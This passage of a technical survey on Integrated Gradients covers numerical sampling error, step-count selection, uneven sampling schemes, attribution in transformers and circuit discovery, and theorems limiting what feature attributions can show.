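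This also makes IDGI a different attribution method from IG. For F = 2x₁ + x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), the output rises by 2 and IG gives (2, 0). The gradient is (2, 1), so IDGI divides the rise in the ratio 4 to 1 and gives (1.6, 0.4). The second feature gets a nonzero attribution although it did not change, and the completeness gap is still zero.

### The errors measured in 2019

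Measuring how large these errors are in practice requires the exact values, which Sotoudeh and Thakur were the first to compute for convolutional networks. For each CIFAR-10 test image and each of the three networks whose segments they counted, they computed exact IG against a black baseline. They then compared it with a left sum that used the step count recommended by the stopping rule, at which the attributions approximately add up to the output change.

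In a second experiment, they increased the number of samples until the attributions came within 5% of the exact ones. Sometimes five samples gave a very accurate result but four or six gave a poor one, which they call a "lucky guess" situation. So they also required the error to stay within 5% when they took up to five more samples. The averages exclude images that needed more than 1,000 samples.

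| Network | Mean relative error under the stopping rule | Samples for 5%, left | Samples for 5%, right | Samples for 5%, trapezoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 24.95% | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 24.05% | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 45.34% | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The first column shows that attributions can add up correctly and still be wrong by a quarter or nearly a half. This may be partly due to how the rule chooses the step count. The gap fluctuates as the count rises, so a user who stops the first time it is small enough is more likely to stop at a count where the errors happen to cancel. Requiring the gap to stay small over the next few counts would help, though in the two-feature example only an odd count would reveal the problem.

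These percentages are means of relative errors, so pixels whose exact attribution is close to zero can inflate them. If a pixel's exact attribution is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.002, the error is 100%, but nobody would see the difference in a saliency map. The percentages were also measured on only three small networks from 2019, so they don't provide an error rate for IG in general.

The remaining columns are more favorable to sampling. Left sums reached 5% accuracy with roughly 20 to 50 times fewer gradients than exact IG. The trapezoid rule reduced the average number of samples by a further 33%, 39% and 17% on the three networks. Since it differs from a left sum only at the ends of the path, the saving must come from giving the black baseline half the weight and including the gradient at the image. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the trapezoid rule as the default, but on every network they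 found images for which it was less accurate than left and right sums.

### The reviewers' objections

The three NeurIPS reviewers of Sotoudeh and Thakur's paper disagreed about how much these results mattered. One considered the study of IG's sampling errors an important contribution. Another wanted experiments showing whether exact IG produces better saliency maps than sampled IG. The published paper has no such experiments. It shows that sampled attributions differ from exact ones, but not that the exact ones lead people to better conclusions.

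A trapezoid sum can be expected to beat a left or right sum on average, because it halves the worst error from a jump, but it is not always better, as the three-step example showed. The third reviewer asked whether it is always better, which would mean the measurements had revealed nothing new. But the measurements showed how many samples it saves, which Sotoudeh and Thakur could not have learned from theory alone. The same reviewer asked for the variance behind the average sample counts. The published table still contains only averages, which is a weakness for anyone choosing a step count that works for nearly every image.

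Later results have not settled whether greater accuracy makes better explanations. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) found that scores on tests of explanation quality improved with more steps on the image classifier Inception V3. Swain and Singhi report a similar improvement with better-placed samples. But they assume that the true attributions would generally score higher than inaccurate ones, which is what the second reviewer wanted someone to show. Feng and colleagues compared sampled and exact IG on the same polynomial networks, and the two scored nearly the same on tests that remove or keep the highest-ranked nodes. The sampled version used 50 points, and polynomial networks are smooth, so its attributions were probably close to exact. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about attributions that are wrong by 25%.

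### Uneven sampling

Equal steps waste samples if the gradient changes quickly on one part of the path and hardly at all on the rest. For one image, Bhat and Raychowdhury plot a class probability that reaches 0.83 at α = 0.25 and ends at 0.89. Three quarters of evenly spaced samples would fall on the part of the path where the probability rises by only 0.06.

Their method first divides the path into a few equal intervals and computes the probability at the ends of each. It then allocates steps to each interval in proportion to the square root of the change in probability there. For example, suppose there are 40 steps and the probability rises by 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 over four intervals. The square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the intervals get 20, 10, 5 and 5 steps. Allocating steps in direct proportion to the changes would give about 29, 7, 2 and 2. Bhat and Raychowdhury found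 that direct proportion left too few samples where the probability changed little.

On Inception V3, the method reached the same completeness gap 2.6 to 3.6 times faster than equal steps did. The extra forward passes took at most 3.2% of the time. With more than eight intervals, the gap grew again because some intervals received almost no steps. The gap was the only measure of accuracy, so the experiment does not show how well the method estimates the attributions of individual pixels.

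Methods that place samples according to the change in output put few or none where the output is constant, but features can have large contributions there that cancel. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂ − 1) is zero along the whole straight path from (0, 0) to (3, 3), so the change in output can't be used to decide where to sample, even though both features have nonzero contributions.

Swain and Singhi's method, RiemannOpt, uses changes in the gradient instead. If g(α) is the quantity to integrate, the error of a left sum with points αₖ is at most about

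½ Σₖ |g′(αₖ)| (αₖ₊₁ − αₖ)².

To make the bound small, the samples should be twice as dense where g changes four times as fast. RiemannOpt estimates |g′| by taking 128 evenly spaced gradients for each of 200 images and averaging the differences between neighbouring gradients over all pixels and images. It then searches numerically for the points that minimise the bound. It does this once per network and reuses the same points for every later image.

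On a ReLU network, g′ is zero between breakpoints, so the formula makes little sense for a single image at very fine spacing. The differences, averaged over many images and pixels, still show where breakpoints with large jumps tend to lie. For IG on Inception V3, these breakpoints tended to lie around α = 0.1, where the image is just bright enough to recognise.

Swain and Singhi tested the points on about 40,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the completeness gap as a percentage of the change in output.

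| Method | 16 samples | 32 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IG, equal steps | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| IG, RiemannOpt | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Blur IG, equal steps | 88.6% | 55.4% | 26.8% | 11.4% |
| Blur IG, RiemannOpt | 26.9% | 12.3% | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Guided IG, equal steps | 78.6% | 78.8% | 72.5% | 61.2% |
| Guided IG, RiemannOpt | 66.6% | 73.1% | 71.1% | 61.0% |

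The fourfold reduction in samples that the paper highlights comes from Blur IG, where 16 chosen samples do as well as 64 equal steps. For ordinary IG, the benefit is large at 16 samples but gone by 128, where the average gap is still above the recommended 5%. Guided IG has a gap of more than 60% even with 128 samples, which may be partly because its path changes with the number of samples.

When samples are unevenly spaced, each gradient must be weighted by the width of its step. Take the saturating function F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with input 2, whose gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. With three samples in the first half and one in the second, the plain average is 0.75, which gives an attribution of 1.5. Weights of 1/6 for each of the first three samples and 1/2 for the last give the correct attribution of 1. A plain average of uneven samples estimates a different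 integral, which gives more weight to the densely sampled parts of the path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that completeness generally fails for such weighted integrals.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, deliberately change the weights. Their method, IDG, multiplies each gradient by dF/dα, so stretches where the output is flat contribute nothing. Nearly all of the integral then comes from a short part of the path, which equal steps sample poorly. They therefore measure the output at evenly spaced points first, then place the samples in proportion to how much the output changes. In their example, 50 samples placed this way gave an IDG map equivalent to one from 600 equal steps.

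That figure does not apply to IG. When Walker and colleagues used the same samples for plain IG on a ResNet101, the insertion score rose from 0.513 to 0.532 and the deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.167 to 0.146, an effect they describe as minor. IDG cannot use the ordinary stopping rule because its attributions add up to the integral of (dF/dα)², not to the change in output. For the saturating function, that integral is 2, but the output rises by only 1. This function is therefore a counterexample to Walker and colleagues' claim that IDG satisfies completeness on functions that never decrease.

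### Checks without exact values

When exact values are unavailable, comparing the individual attributions at different step counts is a better check than the gap. Hesse and colleagues compared sampled IG on AlexNet with a 300-step version and found 128 steps sufficient. They chose 300 because Sundararajan and colleagues had given it as the upper end of the usual range. Even 300 steps may not be enough on every network, since Sotoudeh and Thakur's largest one needed 269 samples on average to reach 5% error.

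*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) compares the highest-ranked contributions at each step count with those at 512 steps. The method divides the output change among paths through the network instead of among pixels, but the sampling problem is the same. On 1,012 images of the digit 3, the completeness gap was below 1% of the output change from the start. The rankings needed more steps to settle, so a user who checked only the gap would have stopped too early. At 64 steps, the overlap with the highest-ranked contributions at 512 steps exceeded 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

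*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting graph networks that model the Earth system, reports the gap as well as the correlation between attributions at m and 2m steps. If every attribution is too small by the same factor, the correlation stays at 1, and only the gap would show the error. But doubling the number of steps reuses all the old sample points, and both checks can still miss an error. In the two-feature example, two and four steps both gave (0.5, 0), so the attributions agree perfectly and the gap is zero, even though the second feature still gets no credit.

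Step counts without a common factor avoid some of these coincidences. Another option is to shift the whole grid of samples by a random amount. With two steps and a random shift between 0 and 0.5, the example gives (1, −0.5) two times out of five and (0.5, 0) otherwise. The average over all possible shifts is exactly (0.7, −0.2). The completeness gap is zero for every shift, but the differences between their results reveal the error in each feature.

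### Setting the step count from exact values

For a ReLU network small enough for ExactLine, Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend measuring the sampling error on a test set before deployment and using that error to choose the number of samples. Each later explanation then needs only the sampled computation.

1. Fix the network, the output to explain and the baseline. Collect a few hundred inputs of the kind that will need explanations, and set half of them aside.
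2. Compute exact IG for all of them. For a probability, use the correction for curved outputs to get reference values.
3. On the first half, compute sampled IG with the midpoint and trapezoid rules over a range of step counts. For each input, add up the absolute errors over the features and divide by the sum of the absolute exact attributions. This prevents pixels near zero from dominating the result. If users will only look at the top-ranked features, also check how many of those are correct.
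4. Choose the smallest step count at which, say, 95% of the inputs are within the tolerance and remain so at the next several counts. An average is not enough, because a few inputs can need many times more samples than the rest. Do not drop those inputs.
5. Confirm the choice on the half set aside, then keep the rule and the step count fixed.

The completeness gap is still worth computing for every explanation in use. If the gap is much larger than those on the test set, the input needs more steps or an exact computation. Retraining the network or changing the baseline or the explained output requires repeating the whole measurement, because each of these can move the breakpoints or alter the jumps in the gradient.

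## Transformers and language models

That calibration needs exact values, and ExactLine cannot compute them for a transformer, the kind of network used in today's language models and many image classifiers. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. Its layers alternate between attention, which passes information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each token's vector separately.

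### Why the path has no segments

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head returns the weighted sum of the values. Queries and keys both depend on the input, so even in the first layer a score is quadratic in α. The weights then multiply values that also depend on the input.

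Take a head that attends to two tokens, one of which has score 0 and value 0. If the other has score x₁ and value x₂, the head returns

F(x₁, x₂) = σ(x₁) x₂,

where σ is the sigmoid. From baseline (0, 0) to input (2, 1), the gradient at α is (α σ′(2α), σ(2α)), which changes at every point of the path. This integral happens to have a closed form, and the attributions are (0.164, 0.717), which add up to the output of 0.881. For a stack of such layers there is generally no closed form.

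Gauss–Legendre quadrature is exact for polynomials, so products alone would not rule out an exact computation. But the softmax contains exponentials, and the normalisation in a transformer divides each vector by a measure of its own size. Because this divisor depends on the input, the normalisation is not linear, unlike batch normalisation after training. Many MLPs also use GELU, which resembles ReLU but has a continuously varying slope. Replacing GELU with ReLU would not make the network piecewise linear, because attention and normalisation would remain.

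Users of IG on transformers therefore have to approximate the integral by sampling gradients along the path. Smoothness helps, because the midpoint and trapezoid rules regain their usual advantage over left and right sums once the steps are short enough. The step length needed depends on the model and the baseline.

### From words to vectors and back

IG on text interpolates between embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, because there is no word halfway between "key" and "cabinet". The points strictly between baseline and input are sequences of vectors that generally match no token, and the model was not trained on such sequences.

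IG gives one attribution per embedding coordinate, often thousands per token. Summing a token's attributions gives it a single score and preserves completeness. Other ways of combining them, such as taking the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares), do not preserve completeness and can change the ranking of tokens. For example, if one token's attributions are 3 and −2 and another's are 1 and 1, the second token ranks higher by sum (2 against 1), but the first ranks higher by norm (3.6 against 1.4).

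*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* computes a separate attribution for each token of the model's answer, takes absolute values, and sums them over the answer and the pieces of each input word. This keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling, but the result no longer shows whether a word supported or opposed the answer.

The same paper uses the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline, on the grounds that it is neutral and every model defines one. Its neutrality is doubtful, because start and end tokens can act as attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention whatever the text means. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) avoided these tokens as filler for that reason, though it still used Qwen's padding token, which doubles as its end-of-text token. A vector of zeros avoids special tokens but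 causes a problem with normalisation. A third option is another sentence of the same length, which makes the attribution a comparison between two sentences.

### How many steps

In May 2025, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500 on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 examples from each of three question sets. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness gap changed little beyond about 500 steps. Qwen converged more slowly and less regularly, possibly because its architecture differs, so the main experiments used 1,000 steps for it. These counts exceed the usual 20 to 300, and each token of the answer needs its own run. The test measured the completeness gap but did not measure errors in individual tokens' attributions.

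The paper used the attributions to improve the models' explanations of their own answers. Each model was given the five highest-scoring input words and asked to revise its explanation. In the test, a word was inserted that changed the model's answer, and an explanation failed if it didn't mention that word. Explanations failed 54.8% of the time before revision and 36.3% after revision with IG. The rate was 36.0% with attention weights and 37.2% when the model was instead asked which words mattered. IG took hundreds of gradient computations but worked about as well here as that one extra prompt.

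### Trouble near the zero baseline

Liu and colleagues argue that IG is a poor fit for language models. They examined the gradients along a path from all-zero embeddings to the embeddings of a sentence for which a Llama model predicted the word "liberal". The plain gradient at the input identified "Columbia" as the main influence. Near the start of the path (α = 0.01), the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often scored highest. After integration, the early tokens scored so highly that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

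Normalisation can produce large gradients near zero by itself. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂² + 0.0001),

where the small constant prevents division by zero, as in real normalisation layers. On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the output has risen to 98% of its final value of 0.6 by α = 0.01 and is nearly flat afterwards. A right sum with 20 steps starts at α = 0.05 and misses almost the whole rise. It returns about (1.38, −1.38), which adds up to 0.001 instead of 0.6. The two entries nearly cancel in a sum, but their norm is 1.95, so a method that ranks tokens by norm would report a large influence.

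Liu and colleagues used a zero baseline, a right sum with 20 steps, and the norm. How strongly the toy example applies to their models depends on how large the embeddings are relative to the constant, but some of the distortion they found may come from these choices rather than from IG itself.

Their alternative needs one backward pass and no baseline. Let y be the model's final vector, from which it computes the next-token probabilities, and let J_t be the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding of token t. The influence of token t is the norm ‖vᵀJ_t‖, where the direction v depends on what one wants to explain.

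- Semantic Scope uses the output weights of a chosen word, which gives the size of the gradient of that word's logit.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the whole probability distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself, because a longer y makes the distribution more sharply peaked.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on six models and two tasks: predicting the last word of a story passage and translating from German. They replaced the highest-ranked 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table shows the scores for four of the twelve model-task combinations. A more negative score is better.

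| Model and task | Random | IG | Gradient times input | Fisher Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.41 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.20 |

The best of the three Scopes significantly beat the better of IG and gradient times input in 10 of the 12 combinations. This comparison somewhat favours the Scopes, because it picks the best of three methods on one side and the best of two on the other. Gradient times input beat IG in seven combinations, lost in three and tied in two, so averaging over the path often made the ranking worse in this set-up. Nobody has shown whether 500 steps and summed coordinates would change that.

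The Scopes measure how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each token, so their scores do not add up to a change in output, and Semantic Scope has the same saturation problem as any plain gradient.

### Scoring the connections inside a model

IG is also used to find circuits, the small parts of a model that carry out a particular task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are its attention heads and MLPs. Each node receives the sum of earlier nodes' outputs, and each connection from an earlier node to a later one is an edge. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges.

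Activation patching measures an edge's importance directly. It uses a pair of inputs, such as the clean sentence "The keys on the cabinet", which requires "are", and the corrupted sentence "The key on the cabinet", which requires "is". The method runs the model on the clean sentence with a single edge set to its value from the corrupted sentence, and records the change in performance. This takes a separate run for every edge.

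Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects at once. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(clean sentence),

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs for the clean and corrupted sentences, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. This is essentially gradient times input with the corrupted sentence as the baseline, so it fails where the loss is flat. EAP-IG, the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced, averages the gradient over m mixtures of the two sentences' embeddings, z and z′:

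(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), with k from 1 to m.

Averaging also allows the loss to be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. EAP cannot use this loss because both the divergence and its gradient are zero when nothing has been altered, which would make every EAP score zero.

The scores do not divide up the change in output as IG does, because the embeddings move along a straight line but the values inside the network generally do not. For example, let h = ReLU(x − 1) be an internal value and F = 1 − ReLU(1 − h) the output, and let x go from 0 to 3. Then h rises from 0 to 2 and F from 0 to 1. The gradient of F with respect to h is 1 for the first two thirds of the path and 0 afterward, so the score is 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 in size, although the output changed by only 1. A variant that interpolates the internal values avoids this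 error for a single node, but it is slower, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about the same as the original method.

### Testing circuits by intervention

Since the scores need not sum to any particular total, Hanna and colleagues judged them by the circuits they produce. They built each circuit from high-scoring edges, then ran the model on clean inputs while giving every edge outside the circuit its value from a corrupted input. A circuit scores 1 if the model performs as well as it does without this intervention, and 0 if it performs as it does on corrupted inputs. They tested GPT-2 small on six tasks.

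| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Name the person who receives an object | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6; activation patching exceeds 0.8 |
| Choose a pronoun for a stereotyped job | Both exceed 0.8; patching is better for circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Give an end year later than the start year | EAP-IG about 0.1 higher than EAP on small circuits |
| Name the country of a capital | EAP-IG at least 0.2 higher at every size |
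| Make the verb agree with the subject | EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges; EAP-IG does not |
| Name the category of a thing | With 2,000 edges, EAP is halfway; EAP-IG with KL divergence reaches 1 |

On verb agreement, EAP missed the essential edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP. Overlap with a known circuit would not have been an adequate test, because on the first task, the smallest EAP circuit containing 90% of the nodes in a circuit found by hand had a score of 0.

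EAP-IG succeeded without an accurate integral. Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three would have been enough. Averaging only the gradients at the clean and corrupted sentences did about as well on every task except verb agreement. EAP-IG's estimates of the patching effects were not consistently more accurate than EAP's, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with patching than EAP's did. It did better on roughly the top 50 edges, which matter most for a small circuit. Hanna and colleagues suggest that few steps suffice because a clean and a corrupted sentence are much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

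With so few steps, the choice of points may matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses five steps, but its printed formula is a left sum, which includes the corrupted sentence and leaves out the clean one. Hanna and colleagues do the reverse, though both papers call the method EAP-IG.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test for such methods. It covers four tasks: identifying the recipient of an object (40,000 examples), two-digit arithmetic (about 75,000), simple multiple-choice questions about colours (260) and school science questions (7,500). The models range from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Each example comes with fixed altered inputs, and final scores use a private test set. The choice of altered input defines the task, much as a baseline does in IG. For instance, replacing a name with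 a random one tests whether the model prefers the right name to the random one.

The benchmark measures each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. At each size, the recovered share of performance is

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m is a difference of logits and "empty" means that every component has its altered value. One score is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, which rewards circuits that perform well. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards circuits that behave like the full model. If a circuit leaves out components that hurt performance and reaches f = 1.3, the first score improves and the second gets worse.

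By this definition, circuits with up to 2% of the edges cover only 2% of the range of sizes, even though these are the circuits people hope to understand. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a known circuit, which let them check the selected edges directly.

Attribution patching methods and methods that learn which edges to keep did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the benchmark, reports good results from combining several methods and from filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) applied EAP-IG to find the connections behind the exaggerated confidence that language models express. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and both forms of EAP-IG still need a corrupted input that lines up with the clean one, and that many behaviours have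 no obvious input of this kind.

### Attribution graphs

Another approach gets exact sums by changing the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the MLPs of a language model with a trained substitute made of many features. Each feature is inactive on most inputs and often has a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, the paper also holds the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values in the original model. Every remaining step between features is linear, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of each earlier feature's activity times a fixed weight, plus contributions from the token embeddings and constants. The attribution graph shows these contributions as edges from the prompt to the predicted word.

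Holding attention weights fixed resembles replacing a ReLU by its on/off matrix, except that attention weights change as soon as the input does. For F = σ(x₁) x₂ at the input (2, 1), fixing the attention weight σ(x₁) at 0.881 gives the linear function 0.881 x₂. Its attributions are (0, 0.881), compared with (0.164, 0.717) for IG. Both pairs add up to 0.881, but the first gives no credit to x₁, which determines how much attention the token receives.

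The substitute features do not reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the original output minus the substitute's. Because these terms guarantee that the substitute matches the original exactly on the prompt, the match is not evidence that the features are good.

They also measure the mismatch by removing the error terms and checking how often the substitute predicts the same next token as the original. For a single graph, they calculate what share of the influence on the output comes through features rather than error terms. If a node receives 3 units from features and 1 from an error term, for example, the features account for 75% of its input. One of these measures is called completeness, but it is unrelated to IG's completeness. They also change a feature's activity in the original model and compare the effects with those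 in the substitute, which can reveal a wrong mechanism even when the outputs agree.

Other methods change the gradient computation but not the model's predictions. Myana and colleagues mention AttnLRP, which has special rules for passing credit back through attention, and LibraGrad, which rebalances the gradients in a transformer. They warn that the results of such modified backward passes need careful interpretation because they no longer come from the model's own gradients.

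## What may be inferred from a correct attribution

Even an attribution with no numerical error supports fewer conclusions than people tend to draw from it. If a loan applicant's income added 1 to her score, it doesn't follow that a higher income would raise the score further. Nor does an attribution of zero to a watermark imply that the classifier ignores watermarks. Models with a single feature are enough to show why.

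### Three models with the same attribution

The following models all have baseline 0 and input 1.

| Model | F(0) | F(0.5) | F(1) | F(1.1) | IG | Slope at the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 2x − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C: 4x − 6ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −2 |

With one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal F(1) − F(0), however the model behaves between 0 and 1. Raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of model A, leaves model B unchanged and lowers the output of model C. The applicant therefore cannot tell from a positive attribution whether to raise or lower the feature.

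An attribution of zero doesn't show that the output is insensitive to the feature, either. The function 2x − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at the input x = 1, so IG returns 0. But its slope at the input is −2, so the output depends strongly on the feature there.

The sign of an attribution also depends on which side of the baseline the input lies on. For F(x) = x with baseline 0 and input −1, the attribution is −1, even though raising x raises the output. Dividing the attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ removes this effect and gives the average slope along the path, which is 1. The average slope is also 1 in models B and C, so the division does not help with them.

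On a piecewise-linear network, one can say exactly how the average slope differs from the slope at the input. If the slope jumps by Jₖ at the breakpoint αₖ, then

slope at the input = average slope + Σₖ αₖJₖ.

In model C, the slope falls from 4 to −2 at α = 0.5, so the formula gives a local slope of 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2. Computing IG exactly already produces the gradient on the last segment, which gives the local slope directly, but summing the segments discards it.

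### What does follow

Some weaker conclusions are safe.

- If a feature's attribution is not zero, the output depends on that feature somewhere on the path.
- If a feature rose from its baseline value and its attribution is positive, then somewhere on the path raising that feature raises the output. An average of slopes can't be positive if none of the slopes is.
- If the model is a sum of functions of single features, resetting one feature to its baseline value lowers the output by exactly that feature's attribution.

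The last conclusion fails when features interact, as with min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where IG gives x₂ nothing although the output needs it.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the problem with the three models is general. Their theorem covers every complete and linear attribution method, including IG and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

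Complete has its usual meaning, except that the baseline may be a random draw from a distribution. The attributions then add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Linear has a narrower meaning than in the original list of IG's properties. It says that if a model is a sum of functions of single features,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

then feature j receives the attribution that it would receive from fⱼ alone. IG satisfies this because it adds up attributions over sums and gives nothing to a feature on which a function does not depend.

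The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the baseline must have some chance of lying outside the neighbourhood of x that the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must contain piecewise-linear functions with any behaviour inside that neighbourhood and any continuation outside it. Networks with ReLU layers meet the second assumption.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the model is constant in feature j while xⱼ stays within δ of its current value, and the alternative that the output varies significantly there. A test looks only at the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure its quality:

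- Specificity is the probability of not rejecting a true null hypothesis.
- Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting a false one.

Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model on which the test does worst among those that fit the description. A perfect test has the value 1 for both. Someone who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability q has specificity 1 − q and sensitivity q. The theorem states that no test based on a complete and linear attribution can beat this:

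specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Models B and C illustrate the main idea of the proof. Near the input, B is flat and C is not, but both have attribution 1. A test based only on the attribution must therefore reject the hypothesis of flatness with the same probability q for both. It is right about B with probability 1 − q and about C with probability q, so its specificity is at most 1 − q and its sensitivity at most q.

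The general proof builds such pairs for any two kinds of local behaviour.

1. Take a model that is a sum of functions of single features. Linearity and completeness together fix the attribution to feature j at fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baselines.
2. Leave fⱼ alone within δ of xⱼ, and raise or lower it elsewhere. The local behaviour stays the same, but the average over the baselines moves, and the attribution can take any value.
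3. Do this to one model that fits the null hypothesis and another that fits the alternative, until their attributions agree. No test can then tell them apart.

The altered models can be simple. B and C have one breakpoint each, and Bilodeau and colleagues stress that for every model on which a test gives the right answer, there is an equally simple one on which it gives the wrong answer.

The theorem rules out inferring the model's behaviour near x from the attribution. Completeness and linearity are still compatible, since IG satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

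### Simple polynomials

Bilodeau and colleagues report in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the sign of the attribution is also wrong at least a quarter of the time for simple polynomials, which have no sharp bends. Their proof assumes that the baseline has mean zero without stating this as a condition, so the result does not cover IG from every choice of single baseline.

The function F(x) = x² shows how such errors arise. Suppose inputs and baselines are both spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average output over the baselines is 1/3, so the attribution is x² − 1/3, while the slope is 2x. At x = 0.5 the attribution is about −0.08, although raising x raises the output. The attribution and the slope have opposite signs for x between 0 and 0.577 and for x below −0.577, which is half of all inputs.

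With the single baseline 0, the attribution is x² and the change in the feature is x. Dividing the attribution by the change gives x, which always has the same sign as the slope. So on a parabola, the errors depend on the baseline and on how one interprets the attribution. Dividing would not prevent the errors on model C.

### Experiments on trained networks

A worst-case theorem does not show how often ordinary networks behave like model C. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks to high accuracy on each of several data sets and examined 20 test examples. They used the attributions to answer two kinds of question.

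- Recourse: does the output increase or decrease when the feature increases?
- Spurious features: does the output vary with the feature near this example, or is it flat?

They then compared the answers with the networks' actual behaviour on datasets including wine measurements and CIFAR-10 photographs. For both IG and SHAP, the combinations of sensitivity and specificity were close to those achievable by random guessing.

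Some of the tests were right more than half the time, but that doesn't show that the attributions helped. If 80% of the features in a sample affect the output, someone who always answers "it varies" is right 80% of the time without looking at the attributions. IG and SHAP did no better than guessing with the same imbalance.

The paper plots its experimental results as curves but does not give the areas under them, so it is hard to say how far any method was from chance. The experiments also estimated IG from only 20 points on the path, far fewer than Sotoudeh and Thakur's CIFAR-10 networks needed on average to get within 5% of the exact value. Some of the failure on images may therefore be numerical error. This does not affect the theorem, which assumes correct values.

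### How much a worst case matters

The theorem assumes only that the model belongs to a rich class, but users often know more about their model. Suppose a lender has built a score that can never fall when income rises. A positive attribution for an income above the baseline then cannot mislead the applicant about the direction of income's effect, because the design rules out models like C. But the applicant would know the direction from the design, without seeing the attribution.

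Knowing that the slope changes slowly also helps. Suppose that ∂F/∂xᵢ changes at a rate of at most K as α goes from 0 to 1. Its value at the input then differs from its average along the path by at most

∫₀¹ K(1 − α) dα = K/2.

If the average slope, IGᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), is larger than K/2 in absolute value, the slope at the input has the same sign. This bound cannot be improved, because the function 2x − x² on the path from 0 to 1 has an average slope of 1, a K of 2, and a slope of 0 at the input. On a ReLU network the slope jumps, so no finite K exists, and one needs a limit on the jumps instead.

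Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make the role of such assumptions explicit in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with all the functions the model could be, given what the user already knows, and keep those that make the observed prediction at x. An explanation is informative if keeping only the functions that would also produce it leaves a set with lower Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

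In the one-feature example, F(1) = 1 and IG = 1 together imply that F(0) = 0. This rules out many functions, but that is not enough, because in a rich class the remaining ones can still take almost any values between and beyond those two points.

Günther and colleagues prove the following results for several popular kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- |
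| Gradient | Differentiable functions | Functions with low gradients and low curvature |
| SHAP | Decision trees | Decision trees of small depth |
| Counterfactual | Differentiable functions | Functions with a limited rate of change |

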